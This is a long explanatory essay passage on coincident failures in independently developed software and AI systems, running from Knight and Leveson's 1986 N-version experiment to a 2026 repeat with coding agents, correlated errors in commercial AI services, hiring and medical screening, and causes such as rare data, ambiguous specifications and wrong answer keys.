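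Two teams made the same mistake of not resetting the estimated acceleration after the whole system had failed, but it never made both their programs fail on the same input. One program failed on 2,197 inputs because of it and the other on 41,528. Therefore, even a complete list of the misconceptions two teams share would not be enough to predict how often their programs fail together. Better training or a clearer specification might prevent some shared misconceptions, but it would not stop different mistakes from causing failures on the same unusual inputs.

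### Objections to the 1986 experiment

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson's result came from a poor development process. In their published reply, Knight and Leveson quote these criticisms and answer them one at a time.

Avizienis described the programming process as "casual", and Joseph objected that the experiment imposed no standard development method. Knight and Leveson answered that letting students choose their own methods is different from having no method, and that the programs were good. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly. They conceded that Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs, so this comparison proves little. But the critics offered no measurements showing that the 27 programs were unusually bad.

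Joseph also considered 200 random acceptance tests far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed, but the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 tests served only to decide which programs were good enough to study. Knight and Leveson also cited another experiment in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

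Another criticism was that the task was too small. The missile specification was six pages long, and one student needed only 327 lines of code. In a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles, the specification ran to 64 pages and each program to at least 1,250 lines. Avizienis and Lyu argued that a bigger task gives programmers more room to differ. Knight and Leveson replied that both tasks were tiny by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program has at least 50,000 lines. They also argued that the longer specification left less room for differences because it prescribed the algorithms and many intermediate results. The Los Angeles researchers had themselves concluded that they had "overspecified" part of the logic.

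The critics also argued that a stricter process had already produced a different result. The Los Angeles teams removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Later tests and inspections found 11 more faults, which also included one identical pair. But as Knight and Leveson pointed out, counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, and the Los Angeles researchers had not published how often their versions failed together. Many of the NASA programs failed together because of faults that were not similar, which supports this reply.

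Those programs also provide some evidence on whether a stricter process would restore independence. According to Knight and Leveson, the teams followed a method close to the one used in Los Angeles, and Kelly was among the researchers. Each program had to pass a separate certification stage of 1,196 test cases before it ran on more than 900,000 further inputs. The researchers still rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Redundancy still helped, because the average version failed on about 60 inputs in 10,000, while the average majority vote of three versions failed on about two.

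A later repetition of the NASA task is more favourable to the critics. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) describes 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong who wrote the program from a corrected specification in 2002. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran every version on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty versions never failed, and the other four failed on 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 inputs.

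Only two pairs of these versions ever failed together, one pair on 25 inputs and the other on 32. Multiplying their failure rates, which assumes that versions fail independently, predicts 8 and 37. A third pair was predicted to fail together about 17 times but never did. In total there were 57 joint failures, compared with about 63 predicted. Both pairs that failed together included the same poor version, in which the students had written the answers to particular test cases directly into the code.

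Four failing programs are too few to establish independence in general, and the Hong Kong teams did make similar mistakes. The acceptance tests uncovered 15 kinds of fault that Cai and colleagues class as related, including one in the display code that affected 13 of the 34 versions. The tests found these faults in time for the teams to fix them. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports a similar pattern in system tests of 20 equivalent programs. Seven of the 61 faults were shared, but most of these were trivial and easy to detect. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

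The critics were therefore right that the development process affects how many shared faults remain, but they had no evidence that Knight and Leveson's result was wrong. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They claimed only that nobody should calculate the reliability of redundant software by assuming that its versions fail independently, and did not claim that such software was useless.

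### Difficulty measured on thousands of programs

Even 27 versions give only a rough measure of an input's difficulty. If 1% of possible programs fail on an input, there is a 76% chance that none of the 27 will fail on it, and it will then look the same as an input that every program can handle. Measuring the difficulty function more precisely takes thousands of programs.

van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, obtained them from the Online Judge, a website where people submit programs to solve set problems and learn automatically whether their answers are correct. The collection contains more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. For most of the problems analysed, each program ran on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs, and comparing its outputs with those of a correct program showed where it failed. The share of programs that fail on each input is then a direct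 estimate of θ(x).

The difficulty function for one fairly simple problem, estimated from over 6,000 programs, was nearly flat, meaning that no inputs were much harder than the rest across the whole population. A randomly chosen pair of programs would therefore fail together about as often as independence predicts. Some groups of programs did fail on exactly the same inputs, usually because their programmers had made the same mistake.

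Pairs of unreliable programs in the collection failed almost independently, but pairs of reliable programs did not. For reliable programs, a 1-out-of-2 system failed on average about 100 times less often than a single version, which means that the second version failed on about 1% of the inputs that made the first fail. That is not far from the 2% in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The formula for the probability of a second failure can account for this difference. If one version fails on an input, a second version fails on it with probability E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. Suppose the second term is 0.01. If an average version fails on one input in ten, the total is 0.11, close to the 0.1 expected under independence. If an average version fails on one input in 100,000, the total is still about 0.01. Under independence, adding a second version would cut the failure rate 100,000-fold, but here it cuts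 it only about 100-fold. Multiplying failure rates is therefore most misleading for very reliable programs, which are the ones that safety engineers most want to combine.

van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, studied 36,123 programs for a single problem in more detail. The task is to start from a whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and count the steps until it reaches 1. They found that pairing programs in different languages increased the benefit of redundancy. Over the wider collection, however, van der Meulen found that the extra gain from mixing C, C++ and Pascal was small.

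The researchers gained a large collection but gave up control over how people wrote the programs. The programs are short, and the programmers chose which problems to attempt and could correct and resubmit a program that received the verdict "Wrong Answer". Knight and Leveson's students worked under much closer supervision, but on only one task.

### The same specification given to AI coding agents

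Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment in June 2026 with coding agents, which are AI systems that can write a program, run it and revise it. They kept the original specification, the 200-case acceptance test, the million random inputs and the definition of failure. Each agent received 15 worked examples and the comparison function, as the students had. Five agent systems, from Cursor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the open-source project OpenCode, ran 23 language models between them. Each model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts.

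Forty-eight of the programs passed the acceptance test. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced wrong outputs. Pascal was the least successful language, with 13 of 23 programs accepted, compared with 18 for Python and 17 for Rust. Twenty-seven of the accepted programs, including every one from OpenAI's Codex, did not fail on any of the million inputs, while the worst failed 10,469 times.

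The 429 coincident failures were nearly four times the number expected if the programs had failed independently, and most of them came from the same geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the agents' programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

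If a triangle's angles are all less than 90°, the smallest circle that contains it is its circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three corners. If one angle is greater than 90°, the circumcircle is larger, sometimes much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they do not.

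This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several vendors' agents. Ron and colleagues compared the failure records of every pair of versions in which both had failed at least once. Among pairs written in different languages, 81 of 146 (55%) had failed on exactly the same inputs. Identical failure records were only slightly less common among pairs from different agent systems (87 of 158, or 55%) than among pairs from the same system (34 of 52, or 65%).

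Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits another fault they found, in which some programs measured an angle from the opposite side to the reference program. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic but not when programs compare numbers to limited precision, and the specification does not settle which to use. The students who compared cosines in 1986 had a similar rounding problem. The circumcircle mistake is harder to blame on the specification, because whether three points fit inside a circle has a definite answer, and these programs sometimes got it wrong.

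### How much the three-version votes helped

Ron and colleagues also calculated how each of the 17,296 possible trios of the 48 versions would perform under majority voting. They counted a vote as failed whenever at least two of the three versions failed, whether or not their outputs matched. The average number of failures in a million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single versions to 68% of trios.

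A simple pattern reproduces these results. It is an inference from the published totals, and Ron and colleagues do not describe it themselves. Suppose that 18 of the 48 versions all fail on the same 419 inputs, that two other versions share 10 failures, and that no other failures coincide. This gives the reported 429 coincident failures. Of the 17,296 trios, 5,406 contain at least two of the 18 versions and so fail 419 times each. Another 46 contain both of the versions that share 10 failures, and fail 10 times each. The average is then

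(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99,

which is exactly the figure that Ron and colleagues report. The pattern also leaves 11,844 trios with no failures, again exactly the reported number.

If this reconstruction is right, voting removed almost all the failures that versions did not share but few of the shared ones. On the 419 shared inputs, the average number of failures fell only from 157 (37.5%) for a single version to 131 (31%) for a trio. On all other inputs, it fell from 230 to 0.03. Most of those 230 came from the one version that failed 10,469 times, so outvoting that version accounted for much of the overall improvement.

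The same reconstruction allows a comparison with 1986. Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the original versions failed, but Knight and Leveson's table shows 21. The figures for average pairs in the table below are calculated from the published results, and those for 2026 also depend on the reconstruction.

| In a million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Versions tested** | 27 | 48 |
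| **Versions that never failed** | 6 | 27 |
| **Failures of the average version** | 702 | 387 |
| **Inputs on which two or more versions failed** | 1,255 | 429 |
| **The same, if failures were independent** | 127 | 115 |
| **Joint failures of the average pair** | 13.0 | 56.8 |
| **The same, if failures were independent** | 0.364 | 0.103 |
| **Lift for the average pair** | 36 | about 550 |

The agents' programs in 2026 appear to have been less independent than the students' programs in 1986. An average version in 2026 shared about 15% of its failures with any given other version, compared with less than 2% in 1986. The number of inputs with coincident failures points the other way, at about ten times the independence prediction in 1986 and less than four times in 2026. However, this measure counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or 18 do, so the total of 429 doesn't show how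 many versions failed on the same inputs. The students made various mistakes that partly overlapped, while the agents made fewer kinds of mistake but repeated one of them many times.

The 48 versions are not a random sample of what coding agents can produce. Several of the models belong to the same family, and each combination of agent, model and language was tried only once. Ron and colleagues expect that repeating the attempts would change the exact counts.

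The two sets of programs also ran on different inputs. In 2026 the coordinates of the radar points were spread evenly between −100 and 100. In the original experiment they ranged from −40 to 40, with some values more likely than others, according to Knight (1987), *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reports the results of running some of the agents' programs again on points closer together. When the average distance between points fell from 104 to 73, the failure rate for three of the programs rose to 3.9 times its original level, while a Python program failed less often. Changing only the random numbers used to generate the inputs altered the number of failures by no more than 10–20%. The 419 shared failures per million therefore depend on how often flat triangles of the wrong size occur among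 the inputs, as well as on how many programs contain the mistake.

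## Deployed AI systems that fail the same people

Nobody depended on the programs in these experiments. But when commercial AI systems fail together on someone's voice, job application or skin photograph, that person has no working alternative.

In a failure matrix, each row is a person and each column is a system. The average of a column is that system's error rate, and the sum of a row is the number of systems that failed that person. In a hiring example from Toups and colleagues, three employers with the same 20% error rate each reject two good candidates, either the same two or different ones. The column averages are the same in both cases, but the row sums differ. This difference matters because a first offer is usually worth far more to a candidate than a second.

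### Nine commercial services and eleven datasets

Toups and colleagues built failure matrices from HAPI, a collection of commercial AI services' outputs on standard datasets in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They studied three competing services for each of three tasks. Services from IBM, Google and Microsoft recognised spoken commands; services from Google, Microsoft and Face++ identified emotions in photographs of faces; and services from Google, Amazon and Baidu classified text as positive or negative.

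For comparison, they used the Poisson-binomial distribution, which allows each service a different error rate, to calculate how often zero, one, two or three services would fail if they failed independently. On DIGIT, a set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. The chance that no service fails would then be 0.783 × 0.741 × 0.528, or 31%. The chance that exactly one fails would be 47%, the sum of three such products, one for each service that could fail. Exactly two would fail on 20% of recordings and all three on 2.7%. All three actually failed on 12.9%, or about 258 recordings instead of the expected 53.

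In all eleven datasets, the three services all failed together, and all succeeded together, more often than they would if their errors were independent. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from Toups and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from those two.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three fail | Expected if independent | Lift | Share of the best service's failures that the other two also fail on |
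|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FLUENT (speech)** | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 | 53% |
| **AMNIST (speech)** | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% | 207 | 13% |
| **SHOP (sentiment)** | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 | 50% |
| **WAIMAI (sentiment)** | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.30% | 22 | 59% |
| **YELP (sentiment)** | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 2.1% | 0.23% | 9.1 | 49% |
| **AFNET (faces)** | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 5.6 | 64% |
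| **EXPW (faces)** | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5.1 | 67% |
| **DIGIT (speech)** | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 | 59% |
| **FER+ (faces)** | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 4.1 | 42% |
| **RAFDB (faces)** | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4.0 | 54% |
| **IMDB (sentiment)** | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.0 | 32% |

The lift is highest where the services are most accurate, in large part because the maximum possible lift is higher there. The three services can't fail together more often than the best one fails, which limits the lift to about 8 on DIGIT and about 490 on FLUENT. On both datasets the actual lift is between half and three-fifths of the maximum. The last column is therefore a better guide to how much a second or third service helps. On nine of the eleven datasets, when the best service failed, both its competitors also failed between 42% and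 67% of the time. If the services had failed independently, that figure would have been 12% on DIGIT and 0.2% on FLUENT.

Rounding also makes the highest lifts uncertain. Toups and colleagues give the joint failure rate on FLUENT as 0.01. If they rounded it to two decimal places, the true lift could be from about 120 to 410. On AMNIST, where the rate is 0.002, the lift could be between about 140 and 280. Rounding hardly affects the figure for DIGIT.

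Toups and colleagues also describe a "leader following" effect. A failure by the most accurate service raised the probability that all three would fail by about 37 percentage points, compared with 16 points for a failure by the least accurate. The first figure has to be larger, because both come from dividing the same joint failure rate by a service's own error rate, and the most accurate service has the lowest error rate. Its size is more informative, since it means that someone the best service fails has few good alternatives.

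The independence baseline does not account for some inputs being harder than others. Toups and colleagues chose it because difficulty depends on who is attempting the task, although they could roughly reproduce the results by assuming that about a quarter of inputs were much harder than the rest. Correcting for difficulty can also hide the shared failures an audit is meant to detect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* shows that when all the models in an analysis are similar, their shared mistakes look like the effect of hard questions, and the correlation between the models seems to disappear.

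Each row of these matrices is a recording, a photograph or a piece of writing, so the audit does not show whether the services repeatedly failed the same people. The services are also several years old. They improved between 2020 and 2022, but seldom on inputs that their competitors also got wrong.

### Two models and two dermatologists

People already rely on second opinions in medicine. Toups and colleagues analysed how two AI models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, and two board-certified dermatologists classified 656 photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Biopsies had established the correct answers. Because there were only two possible answers, whenever two of the four misclassified the same photograph, they gave the same wrong answer, so a second opinion would have confirmed the first mistake.

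The two dermatologists failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. So did the two models, but the excess was larger for the dermatologists. Replacing two doctors with two models would therefore not necessarily make second opinions less independent.

However, the models' shared failures depended on skin tone. On the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' excess of shared failures was higher than the models' for every skin tone, but it did not vary significantly with skin tone. Poor photographs are an unlikely explanation, because a separate group of dermatologists had removed low-quality images and found no significant difference in quality between skin tones.

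A second model therefore added less for patients with dark skin than its overall error rate would suggest. The study is small, though. If the three skin-tone groups were about equal in size, 8.2 points is about 18 photographs. Toups and colleagues left out a third model because it classified almost every lesion as benign. Including it made the shared failures and the differences between skin tones more pronounced.

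### One algorithm used by many organisations

Shared failure could become more common if many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, a situation Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call "algorithmic monoculture" in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They describe a common worry that if all employers or lenders screen people with one algorithm, anyone it rates badly may be "locked out of the market". In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues extend the idea to different systems that share components, such as training data.

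Someone whom one bank or doctor fails can try another, but this doesn't help if they all fail the same person. The problem is also likely to go unnoticed, because each company sees only its own decisions and may not know that its competitors have rejected the same person. No single company is responsible for the combined result.

Discrimination law may not help these people, because it protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, age or sex. When Bommasani and colleagues trained models on US census data, all the models failed the same individuals more often than they would have if their errors were independent, but the failure rates of racial groups showed little such pattern. A check that compares only groups can therefore miss a person whom every system fails.

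Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result is that a shared algorithm can also harm the organisations that use it. In their model, two firms hire one after the other from the same candidates. If they share a ranking, the second firm takes the next person on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first firm's choice, whereas making its own ranking would add new information.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm, and a ranking becomes half as likely for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Two separate rankings produce hires worth an average total of 4.48, while one shared ranking produces 4.43. If the shared ranking is slightly more accurate, with a factor of 0.46 instead of a half, the total rises only to 4.47. Each firm would still do better by adopting the shared ranking, whatever the other firm did, so both would adopt it and the total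 would be lower than if neither had. The loss is tiny, but it shows that a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall.

### Job applicants whom every model rejects

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions by pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. The games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics trains a client's model to distinguish the results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random players. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Bommasani and colleagues counted a "do not recommend" result as a rejection, because a recruiter is unlikely to consider the application further.

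Of the 35,712 people who applied for exactly four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. Of the 522 who applied for ten, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected from all ten. The paper gives average rejection rates between 42% and 50%. At those rates, if the decisions were independent, 3% to 6% of applicants would be rejected from all four positions, and fewer than one in 1,000 from all ten.

These models all came from one company, so they were not separately built. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one client. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application made in that time.

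In a simulation, however, pymetrics scored 939 applicants with 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Bommasani and colleagues then assumed that people applied at random to positions connected to their real choices through other applicants. An applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to reduce the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

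Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Most of these companies probably did not share a screening system, and their rejections were close to independent. Of the applicants with two applications, 58.2% heard from neither company, compared with the 57.7% expected under independence. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of shared rejections may be a feature of centralised screening. But Kline, Rose and Walters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, apart from the traits they were studying. This removed much of the variation that might lead separate recruiters to reject the same real applicants, and under Eckhardt and Lee's model, failures are nearly independent when inputs are about equally hard. The contrast is therefore only weak evidence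 that recruiters who don't share an algorithm decide independently.

Models from different developers can reject the same applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models from ten developers on invented applicants for 76 occupations. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to interview. An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

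They tested each model both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and after the further training that makes it useful as an assistant. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the fully trained models 17.3%. If each model independently had an even chance of preferring either applicant, the figure would be about 1.1%.

Not all of this exclusion is failure. One of the two applicants has to lose, so if all ten models correctly recognised the better one, they would all reject the other. Bone and colleagues found that most of the increase in agreement was unrelated to race, sex or age, and they attribute it to the models becoming better at judging qualifications. The gap between age groups is harder to justify. The fully trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, although the researchers had given otherwise identical profiles different names and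 graduation dates.

### Whether shared failure leaves more people with nothing

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing an algorithm need not exclude more people from work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Even with a single algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up ranks highest among the remaining candidates at the next.

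Sharing an algorithm could still change who gets no job. Whether a shared algorithm or varied ones are more likely to shut out a whole social group depends on the algorithms' biases. Sharing may seem riskier, because one algorithm is more likely to be biased against the group than all 90 are. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that varied algorithms can shut people out without ranking them last. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite.

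A shared algorithm might also leave the same people unemployed year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent job performance. This defence applies poorly to the pymetrics models, at least in the short term, because they relied on game results that stayed the same for up to 330 days.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total welfare loss in its model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Even within that limit, the loss could fall mostly on the same few people.

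Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Speech recognition and diagnosis have no such limit. A speech recognition service, for example, can be improved to recognize one more accent without losing its ability to recognize another. In these cases, spreading the same number of failures over different people does leave fewer people with nothing that works.

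Systems that fail together more often also succeed together more often, and for two systems with fixed error rates, the two increases are equal. Suppose one system fails 100 people in 1,000 and the other fails 50. If they fail independently, both fail the same 5 people and both work for 855. If both fail the same 30 people, both work for 880. Another 25 people now have two working systems, and another 25 have none. For anyone who needs only one working system, a second is a convenience, so the gain does not make up for the loss.

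### Recent tests of speech recognition and breast screening

Few recent audits count the people whom every available system fails, and no one appears to have published a repeat of Toups and colleagues' work with the commercial services of 2025 or 2026. Some newer studies do give the same recordings or medical images to several systems, or to an AI system and a doctor.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports a test of eleven speech recognition systems on the same audio. Systems with similar overall error rates made different kinds of mistakes. For example, some left out many whispered words that others recognised, so a person who often whispers could benefit from switching systems. But every system made errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic, so speakers of those dialects could not avoid errors by switching.

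*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found a similar mixture in speech recognition services from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM. The four differed in which features of African American speech caused the most errors, and Amazon's had the lowest error rate overall. Yet all four had difficulty with vowel pronunciations that their training data probably underrepresented. For example, they sometimes wrote "cot" for "caught" even when the speaker pronounced the two words differently.

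Speakers with dysarthria, a condition that weakens or disrupts control of the muscles used in speech, may have even fewer options. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested eight systems. For speakers with severe dysarthria, the average word error rate across the systems ranged from 49.3% to 77.5%, depending on the speaker. Even the lower rate amounts to about one error for every two words. These averages rest on as few as 20 recordings per speaker, and they don't show whether any single system worked well enough for a given speaker to use.

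The clearest recent counts of shared failure come from breast imaging, although they compare AI with radiologists rather than with other AI systems. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers that developed in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. Reading the same mammograms, the AI system missed 183 of the cancers and the radiologists missed 211. Both missed 145, a lift of 1.7 over the 85 or so expected if their failures had been independent.

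The radiologists missed 211 cancers that doctors found by other means, such as ultrasound, MRI or physical examination. The AI system detected 66 of them, or 31%. A reader with the AI's overall detection rate of 59.7%, but whose errors were independent of the radiologists', would have found about 126. The AI would still have been a useful second reader, but about half as useful as its overall detection rate suggests.

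*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a test in which an AI system read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The second readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and the AI had missed it too in 32 of them. In the other 13, the second reader dismissed a correct AI mark. The second readers could see the AI's marks, so the two readings were not independent. Even so, accepting every correct mark would have prevented only those 13 misses.

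## Why the same inputs are hard for separately built systems

Eckhardt and Lee's model takes the difficulty of each input as given, so it does not explain why some inputs are hard for so many systems. Those inputs may be rare in training data, the task may be ambiguous, or the developers may have used the same data and methods. The systems may also have been right and the answer key wrong. Counting coincident failures cannot distinguish these causes, which need quite different remedies.

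### Rare cases missing from training data

A machine-learning system learns from a sample of cases, and the sample may not include a rare kind of case. Suppose one skin photograph in a million shows a particular disease, and a developer collects a million photographs at random. The probability that none shows the disease is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The probability that two developers both have no photograph of the disease is about 14% (0.37 × 0.37) if they collect separate samples, but 37% if they train their systems on the same one.

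How much separate samples help depends on how rare the disease is.

| How often the disease occurs | One sample of a million misses it | Two separate samples both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100,000** | 0.005% | 0.0000002% |
| **1 in a million** | 37% | 14% |
| **1 in 10 million** | 90% | 82% |

Separate samples help most when a single sample has a roughly even chance of including the disease. They make little difference when the disease is much rarer, because both developers will probably miss it anyway.

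Rarity can produce a high lift even when the developers share nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 such diseases, each appearing in one photograph in a million, and a system fails only on diseases that were missing from its training sample. Each system then fails on about 0.037% of photographs. The lift is 1,000 if the systems have separate training samples and about 2,700 if they share one, so sharing data makes joint failures about 2.7 times as common.

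*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to accurate learning is a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases, and that errors in the training labels matter less. Many real datasets have a "long tail" of such cases. To come close to the best possible accuracy, a system may have to memorise the label of an individual example, meaning that it would probably get that example wrong if it had not trained on it.

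In the skin disease example, the probability that a sample contains exactly one photograph of the disease is about 37%, the same as the probability that it contains none. A system that can learn the disease from one photograph therefore fails on it 37% of the time, while a system that needs at least two fails 74% of the time. If two developers with separate samples both build systems that need two photographs, both systems fail 54% of the time, compared with 14% if one photograph is enough.

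Systems that learn from single examples can also learn labelling errors. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare group. Two systems that learn from the same mislabelled photograph may then make identical mistakes on similar patients.

Real systems may not follow this theory closely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that its mathematical results may not hold for more typical datasets. A system may also succeed on a kind of case it has never seen. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features.

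### Ambiguous tasks

Systems can also fail together because the specification is ambiguous. Suppose it has two reasonable readings, and 70% of teams choose the one its author did not intend. The difficulty is 0.7 for every input on which the two readings require different outputs, and the programs from those teams will usually fail in the same way. Greater skill would help teams avoid the enclosing-circle mistake, but it would not help much here, because each program is correct according to its team's reading.

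Even questions written by experts can be ambiguous. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In a benchmark of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, they repaired the question or the reference answer in 29 cases, for example by adding a missing boundary condition, and dropped one question they could not repair.

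In classification tasks, people may disagree about where one category ends and another begins. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the label that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models got the same 51 of the 1,000 items wrong, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On these items, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. The models may apply a looser definition of contradiction than the annotators did, so part of the shared failure may be a disagreement about what the word means.

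### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key for a question is wrong, every model that answers it correctly appears to fail. Even a few such questions can make independent models look strongly dependent.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and the answer key is wrong on 1% of them. Two models each make mistakes on 2% of questions, independently of each other and of the errors in the key. On the 100 questions with wrong keys, both models answer correctly about 96 times, and the grader marks both wrong. On the other 9,900 questions, both models answer incorrectly about 4 times. The grader records about 100 joint failures. It marks each model wrong on about 296 questions, so independence would predict about 8.8 joint failures. The apparent lift, which is the ratio of recorded to predicted joint failures, is about 11.

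The distortion increases as models improve.

| Real error rate of each model | Marked wrong, each model | Both marked wrong | Expected if independent | Apparent lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1,080 | 180 | 117 | 1.5 |
| **2%** | 296 | 100 | 8.8 | 11 |
| **0.5%** | 149 | 99 | 2.2 | 45 |

In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, questions with wrong keys have a difficulty close to 1, so as the number of models grows, they come to make up most of the questions that every model appears to fail. In the example with a 2% error rate, 96% of the questions that two models both appear to fail have wrong keys. With three models, the share is over 99.9%. A list of questions that every model fails is therefore likely to contain many wrong keys, especially if the models are good.

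The physics audit found that faults in the tests can account for nearly all of a strong model's apparent errors. For the three benchmarks based on public exercises and exams, the physicists examined questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 148 of 152 cases to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

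These faults affected other companies' models too. On PRISM-Physics, one of the three benchmarks, the original grader accepted 13% of answers from GPT-5.6-Sol, 11% from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7.5% from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It therefore rejected all three at least 68% of the time, even if it never accepted two of them on the same question. After the physicists removed 26 of the 100 questions and used a better grading method for the rest, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 94.6%, so all three models can have failed together at most 5.4% of the time.

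Chen found that all 67 language models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, but the same caution applies. A program graded the models by matching their final answers to the key. An earlier grading program in the same study had produced an error of 26 percentage points in one model's measured accuracy, which Chen corrected. Some of the 17 may be real joint failures, and others may be grading errors.

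An error in the program that generates an answer key can affect many questions at once. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of 300 tax problems whose answer program let one line of the calculation fall below zero, contrary to an instruction. Correcting the error changed 27 of the reference answers.

Questions on which all models agree with one another but not with the answer key may have wrong keys. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova et al., 2026) reports 134 such questions in a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. The paper calls these only candidates, because models can also share real mistakes. When two of the three models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Wrong keys would also raise that percentage,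 so it is not independent evidence that the models share real mistakes.

People have to check whether the answer key is wrong, and sometimes they find that it is right. *The Shared Word* (2026) describes a test in which models had to find the one word that fits three clues in Dutch. The researchers reviewed 532 rejected answers that had each occurred at least six times, and only three should have been accepted. The share of apparent failures explained by wrong keys can therefore range from almost none to almost all, depending on the test.

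### Shared data, components and methods

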